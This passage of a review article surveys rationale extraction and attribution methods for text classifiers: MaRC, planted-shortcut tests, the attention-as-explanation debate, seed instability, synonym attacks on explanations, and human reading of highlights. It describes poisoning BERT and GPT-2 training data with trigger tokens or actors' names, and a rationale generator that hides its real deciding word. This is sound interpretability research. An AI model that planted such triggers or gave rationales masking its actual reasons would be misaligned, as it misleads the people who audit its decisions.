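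Every model did best with both inputs, and the best combination also beat an existing rule-based system, which scored 0.721. But a model that receives the full report can use any word in it, so the extra accuracy means losing the guarantee that text outside the extracted sentences had no effect on the prediction. The extracted sentences draw attention to certain evidence, but the prediction may not depend on it.

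The separate steps still allow an expert to correct the evidence before the final prediction. In one case, the system extracted two sentences that denied drug use or drugs at the scene, and it missed an overdose. An expert could fix that selection. When Gupta and colleagues added expert feedback, the F1 score for finding the right sentences rose from 0.602 to 0.684. They didn't measure how much this improved the overdose predictions.

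### A mask for a classifier that stays as it is

*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2023) presents MaRC (Mask-based Rationale Creation), which explains the original classifier. The self-training model that turned the same idea into a network came two years later. Like the explainer that Berman and colleagues trained for DNA, MaRC blends each token's embedding with an uninformative one, but it trains no explainer and calculates a new mask for each text.

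Let λ be a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each word, x the embeddings of the text, and b the embeddings of padding tokens. MaRC makes two versions of the text:

x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)b

x̃ᶜ = (1 − λ)x + λb

The first keeps what the mask selects, and the second keeps everything else. For a class c, MaRC adjusts the mask to minimise

−log p(c | x̃) + log p(c | x̃ᶜ) + Ω_λ + Ω_σ

The four terms are:

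- Sufficiency, −log p(c | x̃). This is low when the selected words alone give the class a high probability.
- Comprehensiveness, log p(c | x̃ᶜ). This is low when the leftover words give the class a low probability.
- Sparsity, Ω_λ. This is the square of the average mask value, so a mask that keeps everything costs 1 and one with an average of 0.3 costs 0.09.
- Smoothness, Ω_σ. This is −1.2 times the average of log σᵢ, where σᵢ is a width that belongs to word i.

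The widths make neighbouring words share mask values. MaRC doesn't set the mask directly, but gives each word i a weight wᵢ as well as a width, and calculates

λⱼ = sigmoid(Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−(i − j)²/σᵢ))

Suppose "good" has a weight of 3 and a width of 2, and all other weights are 0. "Good" then gets a mask value of 0.95, the words next to it get 0.86, and the words two places away get 0.60. With a width of 0.5, the words next to it would get only 0.60. In "not good", a large width therefore brings "not" into the rationale along with "good".

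Brinner and Zarrieß argue that context belongs in a rationale even when it contains no "not", because a reader needs to check that nothing reverses the word's meaning. This is a good reason to show people the context, but it isn't evidence that the classifier used it. The smoothness term is also strong. Doubling all the widths lowers the total by 0.83, while raising the probability of the class from 50% to 90% lowers it by only 0.59. The long passages MaRC selects therefore partly reflect a preference built into the method.

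Removing individual terms supports this reading. Without the smoothness term, agreement with the passages people marked fell from 0.163 to 0.091, but comprehensiveness rose slightly, from 0.518 to 0.535, so the term made the rationales more like people's without making them more faithful. Removing the comprehensiveness term did reduce faithfulness, lowering the comprehensiveness score to 0.304.

### Film reviews and photographs

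Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC on a BERT classifier that labelled 96.5% of film reviews correctly. The human rationales were the exhaustive ones from ERASER. Token F1 and span F1 measure agreement with people on words and on whole passages. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are averages over 19 rationale lengths, from 5% to 95% of the text:

| Method | Token F1 | Span F1 | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
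|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.473 | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.428 | 0.079 | −0.015 | 0.728 |
| Integrated gradients, summed | 0.431 | 0.071 | 0.048 | 0.528 |
| LIME | 0.436 | 0.076 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
| Occlusion | 0.432 | 0.125 | 0.022 | 0.415 |

MaRC agreed best with people, especially on whole passages, while Shapley sampling was clearly the most faithful by these measures. Shapley sampling's sufficiency was negative, meaning the words it selected gave the correct label a higher average probability than the full review did. Brinner and Zarrieß point out that Shapley sampling has an advantage here, because it also scores words by adding them and recording how the output changes. MaRC has a similar advantage, because its training objective rewards sufficient and comprehensive masks and uses the same padding tokens as the tests.

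The results for human agreement also need some caution. Brinner and Zarrieß chose MaRC's settings based on how coherent its explanations were. LIME may have been at a disadvantage because it had to estimate hundreds of word scores from only 50 shortened versions of each text. Integrated gradients depended heavily on how the scores for each embedding were combined. Taking their norm instead of their sum lowered comprehensiveness from 0.528 to 0.274.

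When Brinner and Zarrieß repeated the comparison on film reviews in 2025, MaRC looked less faithful. It scored 0.036 on sufficiency and 0.478 on comprehensiveness, and LIME and occlusion did better on both measures. MaRC still had the best passage agreement of the post-hoc methods, so the readability of its rationales is a better reason to use it than their faithfulness.

MaRC is also slow. It takes two to three minutes per text with BERT because the search needs hundreds of forward passes and gradient calculations. One solution is to train a network to imitate MaRC's masks. In the 2025 comparison, this network agreed with people more than MaRC did on individual words, but less on passages. It also improved sufficiency to −0.016 and comprehensiveness to 0.652. Brinner and Zarrieß think that learning from many texts averages out the odd words that a search on one text can pick up.

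MaRC can be applied to photographs with few changes, because neighbouring pixels can share mask values just as neighbouring words do. Brinner and Zarrieß tested it on 500 photographs with two classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-101 and the transformer ViT-B/16. It had the best sufficiency on both, but only narrowly beat Grad-CAM on ResNet-101 (0.196 compared with 0.197, where lower is better). On comprehensiveness it came third of nine methods on ResNet-101 and fifth of eleven on ViT-B/16. MaRC took about a minute per photograph.

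Even with the same classifier, the mask also depended on what MaRC had to preserve. For one photograph of an animal, preserving the probability of the right class relative to all others gave a mask of only the head and tail, which distinguish the animal from other classes. Preserving a score that depended mostly on the right class alone gave a mask of every part that indicated the animal.

### Why the two approaches rarely share a table

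The 2023 study compares MaRC only with attribution methods. Brinner and Zarrieß left out trained rationale extractors because they usually produce masks of 0s and 1s, which don't rank the words, and because they don't explain existing classifiers, so the faithfulness tests don't apply to them.

Brinner and Zarrieß later found a way around the first problem, which is practical. The second problem is harder. Post-hoc methods can all explain the same classifier, so any difference in their scores comes from the explanations. But a trained extractor comes with its own predictor, so its score depends on both the extractor and the predictor.

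Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, left out select-then-predict models for the same reason. Their method uses different attribution methods to make several candidate rationales for each text, then keeps the one whose deletion changes the classifier's output most. This selection almost guarantees high comprehensiveness, so sufficiency is a more independent test. The rationales were significantly more sufficient than those of a single attribution method in 18 of 24 comparisons.

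The 2025 study by Brinner and Zarrieß did put both approaches in one table. Classification accuracy and agreement with people are reasonable things to compare, since neither requires a shared classifier. The second dataset contains scientific abstracts about invasive species, labelled with the hypotheses they address:

| Model | Film reviews: classification F1 | Film reviews: agreement with people | Abstracts: classification F1 | Abstracts: agreement with people |
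|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part design | 0.930 | 0.449 | 0.753 | 0.286 |
| Three-part design | 0.955 | 0.422 | 0.703 | 0.296 |
| Standard classifier with MaRC | 0.965 | 0.404 | 0.776 | 0.336 |
| Standard classifier with Shapley sampling | 0.965 | 0.390 | 0.776 | 0.301 |

The standard classifier was more accurate on both datasets, by 1 to 7 points. The trained extractors agreed more with people on film reviews, while the post-hoc methods agreed more on abstracts. An abstract can have several labels, and the trained extractors give one rationale for all of them, while MaRC and Shapley sampling can explain each label separately.

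The faithfulness scores are much harder to interpret. On film reviews, the two-part design scored 0.210 on comprehensiveness, below the 0.238 for random scores, although its predictor uses only the rationale. The low score probably reflects how that predictor responds to text outside the rationale, which it was never trained to classify.

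## Which scoring methods find the words that matter

Attribution methods often disagree even when they explain the same classifier. Four methods were used to score the words of one film-review sentence for a BERT classifier. The gradient norm ranked the name "Eastwood" highest, LIME and gradient times input ranked it lowest, and integrated gradients ranked it somewhere in between. A developer who suspects that the classifier relies on famous names can't use these conflicting scores to check.

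The example is from *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021). The researchers planted evidence in the training data so that they knew which words the classifier used. Atanasova and colleagues had earlier used less direct tests to compare a wider range of methods.

### Five properties, three tasks

Atanasova and colleagues measured five properties of each method:

- Agreement with human rationales. The words that people marked should be near the top of the ranking.
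- Confidence indication. A simple regression model should be able to predict the classifier's confidence from the importance scores.
- Faithfulness. The software masks 10% of the words, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, starting with the highest-scoring ones. Performance should fall quickly.
- Rationale consistency. If two copies of a network have similar internal activations for a text, their importance scores should also be similar. If the activations differ, so should the scores.
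- Dataset consistency. This is the same requirement for two texts and one network.

The tasks were to classify e-SNLI's sentence pairs, the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues annotated, and the sentiment of tweets. For each task, Atanasova and colleagues trained five copies each of a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT. They reduced each word's gradients to one score in two ways, by taking the norm and by averaging. For gradient times input, averaging gives the same ranking as the usual sum.

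They scaled each property to run from 0 to 1 and took the mean of all five. Averaged over the three tasks, the results for the main methods were:

| Method | BERT | Convolutional network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, norm | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Gradient times input, norm | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input, average | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| LIME | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
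| Occlusion | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Random scores | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

A gradient method that used the norm came first in seven of the nine combinations of task and network, and LIME came first in the other two. Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods are best overall, and they are also much faster than the alternatives. But how well they do depends on how they turn each word's gradients into a single score. On BERT, gradient times input did about as well as any method when it used the norm, but hardly better than random scores when it used the average. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging so many numbers smooths out the differences between words. Positive and negative numbers can also cancel out.

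The combined score is a poor guide to faithfulness because it gives equal weight to agreement with people. For BERT on film reviews, random scores got 0.517, more than sampled Shapley values (0.481) or occlusion (0.323). The gradient methods also did best on the faithfulness test alone, but that test uses masked texts unlike those in training. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) advise researchers to stop trying to improve results on unreliable tests and work on the tests instead.

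### Planting a shortcut

When an attribution method's highest-scoring words differ from a human rationale, either the method has failed or the classifier used different evidence from the annotator. Planting evidence in the data removes this ambiguity. Bastings and colleagues invented tokens that occur nowhere in a dataset, such as "#0" and "#1". They copied some texts, making the dataset 20% larger, then inserted the tokens at random positions in the copies and labeled each copy according to its tokens, regardless of the rest of the text. They trained a classifier on the mixture and checked whether each attribution method ranked the planted tokens first.

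They tried three kinds of shortcut:

- Single token: "#0" or "#1" alone sets the label.
- Token in context: "#0" or "#1" sets the label only if another special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and the one that comes first sets the label.

The last two imitate real shortcuts. BERT classifiers trained on IMDb film reviews learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review, but "3" alone does not indicate the review's sentiment. Bastings and colleagues also scattered special tokens through ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that a single special token would not reveal the label.

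The method works only if the classifier has learned the shortcut, and two checks tested this. The classifiers were right at least 99.7% of the time on new texts with planted tokens. Classifiers trained on the original data were right on 50% of the same texts, which is chance level, so nothing else in these texts could have revealed the label. Performance on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

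The score is precision, here the share of planted tokens among the top one or two words. On IMDb reviews, with a well-chosen configuration of each method, the results were:

| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered | BERT: single | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, norm | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
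| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The gradient norm, which some researchers had dismissed because it has no sign, was clearly the best method for BERT. With the LSTM, it usually found only one of two planted tokens. On a third dataset, toxic Wikipedia comments, it found a single planted token only 37% of the time with the LSTM, while gradient times input always found it. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients may be less noisy because it has skip connections around its layers, but they did not test this.

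A method's success at finding a single token is also weak evidence that it will work in harder cases. All four methods found the single token almost perfectly in the LSTM, but gradient times input found only 35% of the tokens when context mattered.

Small changes in a method's settings made a large difference to its results. On BERT, integrated gradients found the single token in 99% of IMDb reviews when the baseline was mask tokens, but in 59% when it was zeros. With mask tokens, explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered the figure from 99% to 80%. A paper that reports a result for integrated gradients needs to state both settings to identify the method it tested.

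Both studies found that the gradient norm works well for BERT, but their results for LSTMs conflict. Gradient times input with the usual sum did badly on Atanasova and colleagues' LSTMs but was often the best method on Bastings and colleagues' LSTMs. The planted tokens are better evidence about faithfulness because they provide a known answer, which Sarpong and Commey point out human rationales can't.

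However, planted tokens test only an easy kind of evidence, because each one determines the label alone or with one other token. In an ordinary review, dozens of words may each contribute a little, and nobody knows the correct ranking. A method that finds one decisive token could still rank these words badly. The test also ignores whether a word counts for or against a label, so it doesn't penalize the gradient norm for having no sign. The results come from a single training run per classifier.

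### Actors' names as shortcuts

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) ran a more natural version of the test on GPT-2, an older language model that predicts the next token. They planted the names of real actors in IMDb reviews, always using one name in positive reviews and another in negative ones. Planting the names in only 0.3% of the training reviews was enough to mislead the model. Inserting the name associated with negative reviews into positive ones lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and inserting the name associated with positive reviews into negative ones lowered it from 70% to 33%. Unlike "#0", these names influence the label without completely determining it.

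To test the attribution methods, Eshuijs and colleagues compared the scores for the planted name with those for a random name in the same position. LIME separated the two better than integrated gradients did, and Bastings and colleagues found the same order for most shortcuts on BERT. A new method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), separated them about as well as LIME, with a wider gap between typical scores, and needed one forward pass where LIME needed 3,000.

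HTA scores tokens using attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. It picks the heads whose output favours one label, then multiplies the attention each token receives by how strongly that token's vector favours the label. But GPT-2 may gather information from a whole sentence in its final full stop. HTA would then highlight the full stop, even though the evidence came from other words.

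Eshuijs and colleagues did not test the gradient norm, so their study leaves open whether the best method for BERT also works on GPT-2. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which examined features inside a language model rather than words, found that agreement between attribution methods did not track agreement with the effects of directly changing the features. Several methods may therefore highlight the same word because they share a flaw.

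### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights are tempting as importance scores because the classifier calculates them anyway. In the recurrent networks at the centre of the dispute, each word t has a vector hₜ and a weight αₜ, and the weights add up to 1. The network predicts the label from

h = Σ αₜhₜ

A word with a large attention weight seems to matter more. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this in two ways in *Attention is not Explanation*.

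They first compared attention with gradients and with occlusion, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb reviews, attention had a τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with occlusion. For most datasets, gradients and occlusion agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention. In a much simpler network, where each word's hidden state depended only on that word, τ between attention and gradients was about 0.65. As with BERT, the likely problem is that each hidden state in a recurrent network contains information from other words.

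Next, Jain and Wallace kept every hₜ fixed and changed the attention weights. In one negative review, most of the attention was on "waste", but they found other weights that put it on "was" and gave the same prediction. Shuffling that review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Across the datasets, they could often find very different weights that changed the output by no more than 0.01. The main exception was hospital notes that mentioned diabetes, where a few words revealed the diagnosis and moving attention off them changed the prediction.

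In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. A trained network computes its weights from the text, but Jain and Wallace replaced them separately for each review without showing that any network would produce the replacements. Even if other weights would have led to the same prediction, the network made its prediction with the original ones.

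Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the networks needed attention by giving all words equal weight. The classification score fell only from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb, and from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset. Changing the attention weights will have little effect on a network that barely needs them, so they dropped both news datasets from their later tests.

They then trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the original's. This was harder than altering one review at a time, but it often worked. On IMDb, a network with clearly different weights scored 0.906, about the same as the original.

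Their last test gave the weights to a simpler network that processes every word in isolation:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Film sentences | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

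The original weights were more useful than the simpler network's own weights, so they identify informative words. The weights from the network trained to differ were usually much worse, but not for anaemia, where they had stayed closer to the original weights.

This result relies on a second classifier, as does Denil and colleagues' test of salient sentences, so it does not show that attention explains the LSTM's decision. Jain and Wallace established that similar predictions can come with very different heatmaps, and experiments with the trained networks confirmed this. Wiegreffe and Pinter established that the usual weights are far from arbitrary. These findings are compatible, and neither supports using attention weights as a faithful ranking of words.

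*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone would use attention to rank words by importance when other methods exist for that purpose. Also, the attention weight αₜ gives the share of hₜ in the sum but not which label hₜ supports. HTA is more informative than raw attention because it includes both.

### When two copies of a classifier disagree

Training the same network twice with different random numbers can give two classifiers that make the same predictions and have different heatmaps. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) measured this on four datasets and four transformers. The two copies started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the initial weights of the layers added on top. The researchers took the top quarter of the words from each copy and divided the number of words in both lists by the number in at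 least one. They also compared a trained classifier with an "untrained" one. The average overlaps, out of 100, were:

| Method | Two trained copies | Trained and "untrained" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, norm | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad, norm | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients, norm | 56 | 50 |
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |

An overlap of 68 is higher than it sounds, because in a text of 100 words it means that the two lists of 25 share about 20 words. The remaining differences do not necessarily come from flaws in the methods. In "This movie is great. I love it", one copy might rely mostly on "great" and the other on "love". Both would predict "positive", but faithful explanations of them should differ. Sundararajan and colleagues require equal attributions only for networks that give equal outputs for all inputs, which is a much stronger condition than two copies agreeing on the labels of some test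 texts.

The comparison with the "untrained" classifier is more worrying for the gradient methods, because their top words hardly depended on whether the final layers were trained or random. Some overlap is reasonable, since the "untrained" classifier kept the trained one's encoder, which does most of the processing, and only the layers on top were random. But KernelSHAP's overlap fell to 29, so its scores depended much more on the final layers. The gradient methods' higher overlap counts against the gradient norm as an explanation of why a text got one label and not another, though the norm may still show which words the encoder is sensitive to.

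The researchers also removed words in order of importance until the label changed. On IMDb with BERT, the label changed after they removed 10% of the words with KernelSHAP, 39% with integrated gradients, 46% with the gradient norm and 58% with random scores. KernelSHAP was best in all 16 combinations, which contradicts the ranking from the planted shortcuts. It has an advantage in this test because it also works by removing words.

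All the methods beat random scores on the "untrained" classifiers too, which the researchers count as a failure. That seems too harsh, because a classifier with random final layers still depends more on some words than others, and a faithful method should find those words.

Newer experiments support the view that much of the variation comes from the classifiers. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) trained 200 classifiers per task and explained equally accurate ones with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). In one task, ten-word sentences contained either "John" or "James", and the name alone determined the label. LRP assigned almost all the relevance to the name, and the scores were nearly identical across classifiers. LRP involves no random sampling, and this result suggests it is stable when the classifiers have only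 one clue to use.

The scores varied more when the second class had a random word in place of "James". That class's label then depended on the absence of "John", and no attribution method of this kind can highlight a missing word. The average correlation between one classifier's scores and the mean of the others was about 0.7 for this class. Scores were also more stable when the task was to separate astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts than when it was to separate French news reports from opinion pieces. Loncour and colleagues attribute this to the more distinctive vocabulary of the abstracts, but the texts in the two tasks also differ in language and length.

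Sampling methods such as KernelSHAP add randomness of their own. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) varied the random seeds of the classifier and the explainer separately, using tabular data rather than text. Retraining the classifier generally caused more disagreement between explanations on small datasets, while rerunning the explainer generally caused more on large ones. Running the explainer twice on the same classifier is a quick first check for the explainer's randomness.

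Whether explaining one classifier is enough depends on the purpose. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) argues that explaining one of many equally accurate classifiers is insufficient. That is right for someone who wants to learn which words distinguish news from opinion. But someone who has to account for a particular classifier's decision needs an explanation of that classifier, however unusual it is.

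### When a few synonyms change the explanation

Ivankay and colleagues looked for small changes to a text that would keep the predicted label but change the importance scores. Their attack, TextExplanationFooler, first masks each word to find which affect the explanation most. It then tries up to 15 synonyms for each of these words, one word at a time, and keeps the synonym that changes the scores most without changing the label. It needs only the classifier's outputs and explanations.

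In one film review, the attack replaced "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage". The classifier's probability for "positive" stayed at 0.99, but the correlation between the old and new integrated gradients was below 0.2. The attack worked on gradients, integrated gradients and attention, across five datasets and six kinds of network, and changed the attributions much more than random synonyms did. Changes designed for one classifier also affected others, though less strongly.

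Ivankay and colleagues conclude that the explanations lack faithfulness, but the classifier may have reached the same label in a different way. "Wattage" is an odd word in a film review, and a classifier may ignore it and rely more on its neighbours. Some of the attack's most frequent replacements are not close synonyms, such as "wicked" for "bad" and "whopping" for "great". The attack shows that a heatmap for one text is poor evidence about a slightly different text. It would count against the attribution method only if the scores changed while the words' effects on the classifier stayed the same, and the experiment did not measure whether those effects stayed the same.

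Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tried to determine whether unstable explanations from LIME and two Shapley methods are caused by the classifier or the explainer. They added random noise either to the word embeddings, which affects the classifier, or to the classifier's output probabilities, which affects only the explainer. The ranking of the words changed only when the noise was in the embeddings. The paper concludes that the classifier is probably the main source of the instability.

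The design of the test may explain why the word rankings didn't change even when the noise had a variance of 1, which is very large for numbers between 0 and 1. LIME and Shapley methods compare the probabilities for many shortened versions of a text, and the noise formula has a separate value for each class but not for each version. If every version gets the same noise, the probabilities for a class all shift and stretch together, so the order of the words can't change. A fairer test would draw new noise for every shortened version.

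## What readers take from highlighted words

An explanation can be accurate and still mislead, because people who see highlighted words also guess at the purpose of the highlighting. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that select-then-predict models guarantee only a causal process, in which the generator kept these words and the predictor used nothing else. People also infer an intention, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". In a 1944 experiment, participants attributed intentions even to animated shapes.

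Jacovi and Goldberg think readers are likely to interpret highlighted text in one of two ways. Readers may take it as a summary, made before the answer was known and containing everything the decision is based on. Or they may take it as evidence, selected after a decision was made from the full text. Suppose a model labels a long, mixed review of a book holder as positive. If it highlights only "nice", that choice makes sense only if the decision came first. If it highlights the main points for and against, the highlight looks like a summary, and a customer could dispute the decision by pointing to what the summary includes or omits.

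A select-then-predict model can violate both assumptions, because its generator can work out the label first and then select words that produce it.

### The word that decided the label

In one of Jacovi and Goldberg's invented examples, a model wrongly labels this film review negative: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." In the model's training data, "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review than "disappointed", which also occurs in phrases like "not disappointed". But the generator has learned to imitate human rationales, and people avoid giving a country's name as a reason. It therefore uses "Iran" to determine the label while selecting "disappointed" as the rationale.

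A made-up example shows why this works. Suppose 100 reviews contain "disappointed", and 60 of them are negative. Twenty of the 100 also mention Iran, and 18 of those are negative. If the generator selects "disappointed" in all 100 reviews, the predictor can give "negative" a probability of only 60%. If the generator selects it only in the reviews that mention Iran, the probability rises to 18/20, or 90%. Selecting "disappointed" then gives the predictor the same information as selecting "Iran" would.

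The exclusion guarantee still holds, because "disappointed" is the predictor's only input. But the highlight is a poor summary because it omits "Iran", the word that determined the label. It is also poor evidence, since changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the label positive even though "disappointed" stayed in place. A reader would probably conclude that the model had misunderstood "disappointed" and would have no reason to suspect a prejudice about Iran, whereas a full stop used as a code would at least look wrong.

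The example is fictional, but Jacovi and Goldberg also looked for hidden signals in real models. They trained a separate classifier to predict a model's decisions from the mask alone, without any of the words. On IMDb reviews, where chance is 50%, it was right 69.1% of the time for the 2016 generator-encoder design and 54.2% for FRESH, which trains its two parts separately. They note that this does not prove the predictors used the pattern. The position of a highlight could also be informative without any hidden signal, for example if the verdict tends to appear in different places in positive and negative reviews.

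The proposed remedy, predict-select-verify, reverses the order of selection and prediction. A classifier labels the full text, a selector picks some words, and the classifier runs again on those words to confirm that they lead to the same label. Readers can then safely treat the highlighted words as evidence for a decision already made, and accuracy doesn't suffer. However, because the classifier reads the full text first, the method no longer guarantees that the unhighlighted words had no effect on the decision.

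The remedy may not expose "Iran" either. With the invented numbers, "disappointed" alone still makes "negative" the more probable label, so a highlight of that word alone would pass the check. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the highlight need not contain all the evidence, but a reader who sees one sensible word may not think to look for the rest.

### Long words look more important

People don't take in exactly the scores a heatmap displays. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed each of 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from English reviews, with the words in different shades of red. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so anyone who went by colour alone would have given equally red words equal ratings.

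Colour had by far the largest effect on the 7,500 ratings. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. They were lower in long sentences and higher for words with strong positive or negative sentiment. They depended on how a word's shade compared with the shades of the other words in its sentence, and rose gradually as the experiment went on.

Schuff and colleagues suggest that longer words seem more important because their coloured area is larger. The effect of sentiment suggests that participants partly judged which words would have mattered to them, rather than answering the question they were asked. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they didn't see why it should matter. Such a reader would also underestimate the importance of a full stop that did decide the label.

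Only the distortion from word length appeared in all three studies. The second study gave 25 German-speaking participants a fact-checking task. The third had 60 participants and shaded words by real integrated gradients scores instead of at random.

The third study also tested two corrections. One used the results of the first study to lighten the colours of words that people would probably overrate and darken those of words they would underrate. This removed the upward drift, though the drift had not been significant with ordinary colours in that study. It also replaced the word-length effect with a different one that was just as distorting. The other correction showed each score as a bar, separate from the text, so that long words no longer had a larger coloured area. This removed the word-length effect, but most of the other distortions remained.

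### Three jobs for an explanation

People who misjudge some shades may still learn something useful from the highlighted words. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested this with three tasks:

- Choosing a classifier. Participants saw the same text with highlights from a good classifier and a poor one, and chose the more reasonable of the two.
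- Guessing the prediction. They saw only the three words or phrases that counted most towards a confident prediction, and guessed the class.
- Correcting uncertain predictions. They saw the predicted class, its probability, and the top evidence for and against it, and guessed the true class without seeing the text.

For Amazon reviews, the classes were positive and negative, and 367 crowdworkers took part. For scientific abstracts, the classes were computer science, mathematics and physics, and the 121 participants were graduates and postgraduate students in these subjects and engineering. A correct answer scored 1 if the participant was confident and 0.5 if not, and a wrong answer lost the same amount. The classifier had misclassified half of the texts. Each cell gives the average score for reviews, then for abstracts:

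| Highlights from | Choosing a classifier | Guessing the prediction | Correcting uncertain predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 / −0.11 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
| Random phrases | 0.02 / −0.12 | 0.12 / 0.29 | −0.01 / 0.02 |
| LIME, words | −0.02 / 0.03 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.02 / −0.02 |
| LRP, words | 0.00 / −0.03 | 0.13 / 0.26 | −0.02 / −0.06 |
| LRP, phrases | −0.07 / 0.12 | 0.26 / 0.44 | 0.08 / 0.17 |
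| Adapted Grad-CAM, phrases | 0.07 / −0.03 | 0.65 / 0.53 | 0.05 / 0.06 |

LIME worked very well for guessing the classifier's prediction but did not help with the other two tasks. Its score for guessing was still 0.64 when the classifier was wrong, so three words were enough to lead people to the same wrong class. An explanation should reveal the classifier's prediction even when it is wrong, so convincing words are not evidence that the label is correct.

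Almost none of the methods helped people correct uncertain predictions. With LIME on reviews, the average score was 0.50 when the classifier was right and −0.45 when it was wrong. With random words, the averages were 0.53 and −0.43. Participants seem mostly to have accepted the predicted class regardless of which words were highlighted, which gives an overall score near zero when half the predictions are wrong.

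The task of choosing a classifier was hard to measure because the three crowdworkers who answered each question about reviews agreed barely more than expected by chance, with a kappa of about 0.05. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also found that when two explanations were of similar quality, people preferred the one with more highlighted pieces. A developer could therefore make a classifier look more reasonable by highlighting more text.

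### Words or whole sentences

Phrases worked better than single words for LRP when people had to guess the prediction, perhaps because they preserve some context. Zafar and colleagues, who had found that sentence scores were more stable than token scores, tested whether sentences also help people more. Crowdworkers labelled IMDb reviews as positive or negative, or Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral. One group saw plain text. The other two saw the top-scoring words or sentences for a BERT classifier, covering 10% of the text. The times are averages for a survey of 50 texts:

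| Highlighting | Reviews: accuracy | Reviews: time | Articles: accuracy | Articles: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 2,111 s | 62% | 2,292 s |
| Words | 80% | 2,084 s | 61% | 3,134 s |
| Sentences | 84% | 2,104 s | 65% | 2,047 s |

Zafar and colleagues conclude that sentences are significantly better than words, but their tests of accuracy don't support this. The threshold for significance was 0.017 after correction for multiple comparisons, and the p-values were 0.03 for reviews and 0.10 for articles. Each participant answered 50 questions, so the 2,150 answers about reviews came from only 43 completed surveys, and the 1,950 about articles from 39. The tests treat all of one person's answers as independent, so they overstate the strength of the evidence.

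People labelled reviews most accurately without highlights. Zafar and colleagues suspect the task was too easy for highlights to help. The articles were harder, but their highlights conveyed very little of what the classifier had learned. The classifier labelled 94% of articles correctly, while people who saw the words most important to it labelled 61% correctly.

People's opinions of word highlights are also lukewarm. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), readers of medical documents rated the usefulness of highlights based on attention weights at most about 3 out of 5, while the classifier's predicted probability averaged over 4. Most participants in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake-review detection, judged word highlighting negatively. Participants suggested highlighting fewer words and adding notes on why those words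 mattered, and several proposed combining highlights with a prose explanation.

### Attributions put into words, and explanations in prose

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared attributions with free-text rationales, which a model writes itself instead of selecting text from the input. The judges were language models, not people, and the task was answering questions about Wikipedia passages rather than classification.

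Three small language models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) answered 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about one passage. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, saw the first question and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to the second question, once without an explanation of the first answer and once with one. A useful explanation should make the judge's predictions more accurate.

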